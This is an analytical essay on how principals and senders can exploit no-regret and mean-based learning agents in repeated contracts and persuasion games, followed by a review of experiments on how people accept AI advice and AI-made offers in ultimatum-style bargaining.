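Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the best single choice. The agent in the example earned nothing overall. He would also have earned nothing by always making a moderate effort or by never working, and he would have lost $1,000 by always working hard. His regret is therefore zero, even though he worked without pay for 50 rounds.

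Swap regret also counts improvements that apply only to the rounds in which the learner made a particular choice. If the agent had done nothing in the rounds where he made a moderate effort, he would have kept his $500, so his swap regret is $500.

A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero over time, whatever the other side does. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets the same standard for swap regret. A mean-based algorithm rarely picks an option whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of the best option. Several standard algorithms are both no-regret and mean-based, and these are the ones a principal can exploit. Against a no-swap-regret agent, she can do no better in the long run than with the best fixed contract.

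The distinction between regret and swap regret almost disappears when the learner has only two options. Switching every choice of one option to the other is the same as always choosing the other, so swap regret is at most twice regret. The agent in the example has a third option to fall back on, and the principal profits from the time he spends using it.

### Why she pays first

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no sequence of shares can guarantee the principal more against a mean-based agent than offering one fixed share and then switching to zero. In some settings, she does best by keeping the best fixed share and never switching. She can set the schedule in advance, without watching how the agent responds.

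To see why, suppose that over some period the average share is falling but she is still paying a little. She could instead make all those payments at the start of the period and then pay nothing. The average share would end at the same level, but the agent would keep up his earlier, greater effort for longer. She can keep shifting payments earlier until they are all at the beginning.

The result also holds for more complicated contracts if she only scales all the payments by the same factor. If she can change each payment separately, another sequence may be better. In an example found by computer search, the best contract followed by zero earns her at most 0.753 per round, and a different sequence earns at least 0.764.

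### When the agent gains too

The agent's average payoff over the whole relationship equals what he would get from a fixed share set at the final average share. In the first example, the final average share is 1/3, which gives him a payoff of zero. He gains from the changing contract if the final average share is high enough to give him more than the best fixed contract would.

Suppose the agent can do nothing or choose one of three levels of effort:

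| Effort | Cost to him | Proceeds | Share needed | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $5 | $50 | 0.1 | $45 |
| Moderate | $20 | $80 | 0.5 | $40 |
| Full | $116 | $200 | 0.8 | $40 |

The principal's best fixed offer is a share of 0.1, which leaves the agent with nothing. But over 80 rounds, she can offer him 0.8 for the first 50 and zero for the last 30. He makes a full effort while the share is 0.8, gaining $44 per round, and a moderate effort once it drops to zero, losing $20 per round. Over all 80 rounds, he averages $20 per round and she averages $55.

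An agent with low swap regret would stop working when the payments stopped. The principal would then have no reason to start with a high share, so she would offer 0.1 and he would end up with about nothing, which is worse than a less clever learner does here. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both sides can gain by an arbitrarily large factor, and that small changes to the numbers don't undo this. In their first example, however, the agent gets nothing, as he would from a fixed share of 1/3. A fixed share of 2/3 would be just as good for the principal as 1/3 and would bring the agent $10 per round. The average total in the example is $25, compared with $30 under that contract.

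### When nobody knows how long it will last

The principal has to know when the relationship will end. In the first example, if it went on to round 200 and she still paid nothing, her average would fall to $12.50, below the $20 from a fixed share.

Guruganesh and colleagues suppose she knows only the shortest and longest times the relationship might last. Her extra profit comes from letting the average share fall, which can't go below zero. To stay ahead of the best fixed contract for longer, she has to let the share fall more slowly, which earns her less. Applied to the example, their proof shows she can't guarantee herself 10 per cent more than the best fixed contract would earn her if the longest possible relationship is more than about 148 times the shortest. The true limit on that ratio may be much lower. If she had an advantage when she knew the end, she can still guarantee herself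 some advantage for any finite range of lengths, but it may be tiny.

### The same limits for advice

Lin and Chen apply this kind of analysis to persuasion without commitment, with a receiver that learns separately how to respond to each message. They compare the sender's average reward with the one-shot optimum, the most the sender could get by committing to a policy against a receiver that responds ideally.

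Against a no-regret receiver, the sender can guarantee itself the one-shot optimum minus an amount proportional to the square root of the receiver's average regret. The sender needs to know an upper limit on that regret, but not the receiver's algorithm. In the letter game, for example, the one-shot optimum is 2/3 per student. If the recruiter's average regret is 0.01 per student, the professor can guarantee himself only about 0.51, by recommending about 38 per cent of the weak students instead of the half he would recommend in the one-shot game.

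At 38 per cent, the recruiter gains an average of 0.14 from hiring a student with a letter. With a regret of 0.01 per student, she can mistakenly turn down letters for at most 7 in every 100 students. The professor also gives up about 8 hires per 100 students by recommending fewer weak ones. If he recommended more, she would lose less from each mistake, so she could make more mistakes with the same regret. This is why his loss scales with the square root of her regret, and reducing her regret by a factor of 100 reduces his loss only by a factor of about ten.

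Against a no-swap-regret receiver, the sender's average payoff can exceed the one-shot optimum by at most a constant times the receiver's average swap regret. In the letter game, the professor's average payoff is at most 2/3 plus the recruiter's average swap regret. If the recruiter's average regret and swap regret are both 0.01, the professor can gain at most 0.01 per student from her mistakes, but he can lose about 0.15. The limit holds even if the sender changes its policy every round and sees the receiver's current strategy before choosing. Lin and Chen prove bounds of the same form for contracts.

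A mean-based receiver can do worse than this ceiling suggests. In Lin and Chen's example, situations A and B are equally likely, and the receiver has three options:

| Option | Sender in A | Sender in B | Receiver in A | Receiver in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | Just above 0 | −1 |
| Middle | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Right | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sender wants the receiver to choose Right in B. But if the receiver thinks B is more likely than A, it prefers Middle, and if B is no more likely than A, Right earns the sender zero or less on average. The most the sender can expect to earn in a one-shot game is therefore 0.

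Over many rounds, the sender can do better by changing what a message means. In the first half, it sends message 1 only in A, and the receiver learns to answer with Left. In the second half, it sends message 1 only in B. Left's small total from the first half soon disappears. Middle would have lost 1 every time in the first half, so its total takes almost all of the second half to recover. Until then, Right looks best to the receiver, so the sender gets 2 whenever B occurs. This happens in about a quarter of all rounds, so the sender averages about 1/2 per round.

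The paper's calculation contains an error. In the second half, the sender uses message 2 for situation A, and the receiver still answers with Middle, as it learned to do when message 2 meant B. The paper counts the sender's payoff here as 0, but it is −2 in the payoff table, which would cancel the whole gain. The result still holds if the sender uses a new third message for A, because the receiver then learns to answer with Left.

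### A sender that changes its offer

The results of Guruganesh and colleagues and of Lin and Chen suggest that the receiver Sreenivas and Larson designed is fairly hard to exploit by changing the terms over time. This is an inference, because neither group studies an adviser that takes a share of the receiver's reward.

A receiver with low regret earns at least about as much as its outside option, because regret compares its earnings with those from fixed choices, including rejecting every offer. The sender can therefore get little more than the highest possible total payoff minus that outside option, no matter how it times its offers. In the letter game, the professor's one-shot optimum of 2/3 already equals the highest possible total payoff and the recruiter's outside option is 0, so the professor has nothing to gain from changing his policy or price over time.

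In the grid, the sender may leave the receiver with more than its outside option, because shares move in steps of 0.2. With good visibility, the simple receiver keeps 21.5 if it pays a share of 0.6 for honest advice and 10.7 if it pays 0.8, compared with 11.69 alone. If it kept one running average for accepting, whatever the terms, the sender could ask for 0.8 in nine episodes out of ten and 0.6 in the tenth. The receiver would then average 11.8 from accepting, just enough to keep it accepting every time.

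Sreenivas and Larson's receiver keeps a separate estimate for each offer, so it can learn to accept 0.6 and refuse 0.8. In this example, that is worth almost 10 per episode to the receiver.

The program also holds the sender to its announced ⟨p, c⟩ for the whole episode, which rules out the trick in Lin and Chen's example. The sender can't build a good record for ⟨1, 0.6⟩ with honest advice and then give self-serving advice while still announcing ⟨1, 0.6⟩. It can change its offer in the next episode, but the receiver will judge the new offer by that offer's record.

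Without this rule, a sender at 90° could try such a switch. Self-serving advice would leave the receiver with about −2.4 at a share of 0.6. If the receiver weighted all its experience equally, it would accept about 70 self-serving episodes after 100 honest ones before rejecting looked better. But by then the sender would have been honest about 59 per cent of the time, and at that share the receiver would accept an announced p of about 0.6 anyway. The deception would therefore bring the sender roughly what a truthful offer could, as expected when the receiver has only two options.

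The actual receiver gives recent episodes more weight, so it would start rejecting the offer after five or six self-serving episodes. After that, it would accept the offer only when exploring at random, about one time in 40, so the sender would have few chances to improve its record.

The protection is weaker in the receiver's other decision, whether to follow the advice. A single PPO network makes this decision under every contract. It receives information about the contract, but habits learned under honest offers might still carry over to less honest ones. A sender could try to exploit this by alternating between honest and less honest offers, though Sreenivas and Larson don't report testing this.

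The long-run guarantees are also weak for training as short as Sreenivas and Larson's. Lin and Chen cite algorithms whose total regret grows with the square root of the product of the numbers of options, contexts and rounds. With two options, 36 offers as contexts and 2,000 episodes as rounds, this is about 380, ignoring constants. If rewards ranged from 0 to 1, that would allow an average regret of 0.19 per episode. Sreenivas and Larson's receiver may never reach zero average regret, because it keeps choosing at random 5 per cent of the time.

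A marketplace would have more room to exploit a seller's learning. It can vary its price and the quality of its advice almost continuously, and a seller who has never seen a particular offer has to judge it by similar ones. The marketplace could then raise its price in small steps and benefit from her good experience with the earlier terms. She also has more than two options, since she can follow only part of the advice or put less effort into her shop.

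Lin and Chen's ceiling also assumes that the receiver has no private information. They cite earlier work on auctions and other games where a principal can exploit even a no-swap-regret learner if the learner knows something the principal doesn't. The sender in the grid sees everything the receiver sees, but a seller may know things about her customers and costs that the platform can't observe. In that case, low swap regret might not be enough to protect her.

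## Would a person respond as the learning receiver does?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people accept or refuse a reward share proposed by a learning AI adviser. The nearest evidence concerns how people treat AI advice and how they divide money with machines.

### Taking advice and paying for it

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people took part, some of them as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. According to the paper's full title, people preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. A seller who reacted this way might sign a contract because she liked the adviser, then run her shop as before,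 owing the platform its share and getting nothing in return. But the choice in the experiment was about generosity, and people may pay more attention to advice that tells them something they don't know, such as what shoppers are searching for.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives people the same two decisions as the receiver in the grid. Before each series of rounds, participants choose whether to receive recommended prices from an algorithm, and in each round they can still set a different price. They see average profits from past experiments. Two competitors earned 2,120 each if both used the algorithm and 1,313 each if neither did. If only one used it, that player earned 1,190 and the other earned 1,577.

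Under the participation condition, a player whose competitor uses the algorithm should give up at most about 26 per cent of her profit for it ((2,120 − 1,577)/2,120). If her competitor doesn't use it, she should refuse it even for free. A seller's outside option can therefore depend on what her competitors have signed, which the single receiver in the grid never has to consider.

*PRISM-X* (2026) asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access at that cost, and everyone else got nothing. Because the bid didn't affect the price, people had no reason to misstate what the assistant was worth to them. A fixed weekly price reveals little about how people would feel about giving up a percentage of their earnings, but the same procedure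 could measure that too. Participants would name the largest share they would accept, and the researchers would then draw a share at random. If the draw was no higher than a participant's limit, a contract at that share would take effect.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game, where refusing the proposed split leaves both players with nothing, is the closest test of a take-it-or-leave-it share. The Alignment Forum's *Ultimatum game* describes it as a model of how people divide the gains from a trade when there is no going rate. If a sale would benefit both sides at any price between $5,001 and $7,999, the buyer and seller still have to settle how to divide the gain.

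A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game* reports that people from the same social group tend to offer equal splits and often refuse offers below 30 per cent. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* cites a rejection rate of 40 per cent among human players.

Sreenivas and Larson's receiver has no such standard and should accept any offer that beats its outside option. The results at θ = 0° can be converted into ultimatum offers because the sender's reward when the receiver acts alone is also known there. At low visibility, the two sides' combined reward per episode was 126 higher under contracts than without advice, and the receiver got 27 of this, or 21 per cent. At high visibility, it got about 8 of the 78 gained, or 11 per cent. People often refuse ultimatum offers as low as these.

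However, a person facing such a contract might not see the split this way, because she would see the share she had to pay but probably not what the adviser gained from her actions. At 0°, free advice already benefits both sides equally, so someone who knew this and wanted an equal split would refuse to pay anything. A person's idea of a fair split may also depend on who did the work. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people who had earned the money they were dividing could feel that the other player deserved less of it. A seller who runs her own shop may feel the same about her profits.

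### When a machine makes the offer

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play the ultimatum game both against another participant and against ChatGPT acting on a participant's behalf. The lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.12 out of 10 from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. The difference is statistically detectable but too small to matter much. People also offered slightly less when ChatGPT would be responding (4.53) than when a person would (4.81).

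*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 78 participants that used a longer game. A player who refuses the first offer can make a counteroffer, and if that is refused, the first player makes a final offer. The points lose value as bargaining goes on. People accepted 85.3 per cent of opening offers below half when the offers came from other people, and 86.0 per cent when they came from GPT-5.4.

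GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points out of 100, although 16 would have been enough for an opponent who cared only about money. An opponent who refused could expect to keep at most 40 points at the next stage, because the first player would otherwise wait for the last stage. The delay would make those 40 points worth only 16. People who refused GPT-5.4's offers, which were usually 40 points, asked for about 81 on average in their counteroffers, worth about 32 after the delay. In all 18 refusals, the person would have earned less from the counteroffer than from the offer they refused.

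Acceptance rose to 97.6 per cent in a version where the AI's earnings could go to a participant. Fu and colleagues attribute this to concern for that person. But they told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, to avoid influencing their choices, so some may have accepted low offers because they hoped to receive the AI's points themselves.

Other studies disagree about whether people treat machines differently. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, but would give up more money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which, over repeated play, people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Erlei, Das and colleagues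 (2022) let responders choose between a human opponent, a human with an AI aid and an autonomous AI. According to Fu and colleagues, many preferred a human even when this cost them money.

Fu and colleagues' results show little about how people would respond to very low offers from an AI, because GPT-5.4 hardly ever made them. This may be typical of language models. *How does AI distribute the pie* finds that language models in the proposer's role give up a large part of the total payoff, and even more when the responder is human, with some offering more than half. Sreenivas and Larson's sender tries to maximize only its own reward, so it would be more likely to make people very low offers.

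### What the label does

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied the effect of the label "AI" on its own. Their 2,234 participants bargained over 12 points in groups of three that stayed the same for ten rounds. Any two players could settle the division, and the points lost value while they bargained. Each player's screen labeled the other two as Human or AI, although people made every decision, and nobody knew their own label. Some groups read that an AI player was an autonomous agent, and others read that it acted for a person who had delegated the decisions to it.

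In groups with both labels, players marked as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by those marked as Human. Players marked as Human who faced one opponent of each kind began by offering an average of 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players marked as AI also offered the Human more, with averages of 3.2 and 2.6 points. Players marked as AI took part in slightly fewer agreements, but most of the earnings gap came from smaller payoffs in the agreements they joined. The gap was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as autonomous and £0.148 when they described it as a delegate.

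People played every part under the same rules, so the gap can't be due to an AI bargaining badly. The experiment measures how people respond to the label. A real AI that adapted to its opponents might do better or worse. About 9 per cent of participants said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI.

The lower opening offers show what people give an AI when they can choose the terms, but a receiver can only accept or refuse, and has no third player to turn to. People seem to treat these two decisions differently. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, they also offered less to an AI than to a person (38 points compared with 42), yet accepted unequal offers from both about equally often. When the AI's earnings went to a participant, people accepted more often but did not offer more, which fits the small effect of the delegate label. Someone who could negotiate might therefore try to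 give an AI adviser a smaller share than a human adviser, but still accept the same take-it-or-leave-it terms from either.

### Letting software refuse

A seller could also have her own software answer the platform's offers. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split of a sum in the ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say. They judged it about as appropriate for a language model to refuse a low offer on a person's behalf as for a person to refuse one.

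Whether a person or a model had proposed the split also made no clear difference to the ratings of low offers. A difference appeared only for generous offers, where people considered it more acceptable to turn down 6 or more out of 10 from a model than from a person. When 1,153 British participants rated splits that the recipient couldn't refuse, they judged most splits, including all the low ones, less appropriate if a model had proposed them. Both experiments measured what people approve of, which may differ from what they would do with their own money at stake.

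Software that refuses low offers could also influence what other people are offered. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who tend to copy whoever earns most. Proposers offer either a tenth or a half. Fair offers spread more effectively when the simulation included AI receivers that refuse anything below a half than when it included AI proposers that always offer a half. When the simulated people almost always copied more successful players, about 58 of these AI receivers were needed to make fair offers the norm, while the AI proposers on their own had no effect.

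An AI proposer that offered a half only to receivers who would refuse anything less did better still, because receivers then gained by being strict. A marketplace that could predict which sellers would refuse might likewise give better terms only to them. However, the model assumes that receivers notice how much the strict ones earn and copy them, and sellers may never see each other's contracts.

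### How a fairness rule changes the best share

A seller who earns $1,000 a month alone and $1,500 with advice should pay up to a third of her earnings if she cares only about money. Suppose instead that she refuses any contract that leaves her less than a fraction f of the $500 gain. The highest share she will accept becomes

c = (1 − f)(A − U₀)/A,

where A is what she earns with advice and U₀ is her outside option. Her limit is 23 per cent if f is 0.3 and 17 per cent if f is 0.5.

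A platform that deals with many sellers would also have to consider how many refuse. If it leaves each seller a fifth of the gain and 40 per cent refuse, it collects an average of $240 per seller. If it leaves them half and everyone accepts, it collects $250.

The rule can also change the advice, because the sender can offer better advice to justify a larger share. The most it can get is its own reward plus a fraction 1 − f of what the advice adds to the receiver's earnings. Honest advice is then the sender's best choice only if

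ĉ < 1 − f.

The table applies this to a person in the position of the simple receiver with good visibility, advised by a sender at 45°. It uses the low-visibility results to estimate what each kind of advice is worth, and assumes the sender knows the person's rule and can ask for any share.

| Fraction of the gain she insists on | Sender's best share | Advice | She keeps | Sender gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
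| 0 | 0.78 | Honest | 11.7 | 76.6 | 88.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | Honest | 20.1 | 68.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Self-serving | 18.2 | 64.6 | 82.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | Self-serving | 20.3 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | Self-serving | 22.5 | 60.3 | 82.8 |

Here ĉ is about 0.73, so the sender's advice becomes self-serving once the receiver insists on more than about 0.27 of the gain. A receiver who insists on 0.4, close to the average minimum that Dvorak and colleagues found, keeps only 0.2 more per episode than one who insists on 0.2, because she gives the sender a smaller share but gets worse advice. She still does better under every fairness rule in the table than she would by accepting anything above her outside option, which would give her no gain.

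She may instead cap the share she gives up at, say, half of her earnings, however much the advice adds. This rule is easier to apply because she can see the percentage in the contract but has to estimate the gain.

### Why people might accept more

A person often doesn't know what she would earn without the adviser. The software receiver finds out by refusing some of the roughly 800 random offers it gets during training. A seller who has paid for advice since she opened her shop has no such comparison. If she would earn $1,000 alone but believes it is $700, she should be willing to pay up to 53 per cent of the $1,500 she earns with advice. At a share of 40 per cent, she would think she was gaining $200 a month but would actually be losing $100. If she instead believes she would earn $1,300 alone, she will refuse any share above 13 per cent and may miss a good contract.

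How she makes the decision could also make her more likely to accept. According to the Wikipedia article, people accept unfair offers more often after a delay, so a platform might benefit from giving sellers time to think. If she asked a chatbot whether to sign, it might advise her to accept a contract she would have refused. In the ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 recommended refusing at most 10 per cent of the time, though newer models may give different advice.

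Concern for whoever benefits from the fee could also make people more likely to accept, as Fu and colleagues' experiment suggests. The beneficiary in that experiment was another participant, but a marketplace's fees go to a company, and people may care less about its shareholders.

The seller could learn her outside option by going without the advice for a month. If she normally pays a share of 20 per cent, the test would cost her the $200 she gains from the contract. But one month may not be enough, because her sales also change with the season and her competitors' actions. The software receiver can keep improving its estimate because the grid stays the same from one episode to the next.
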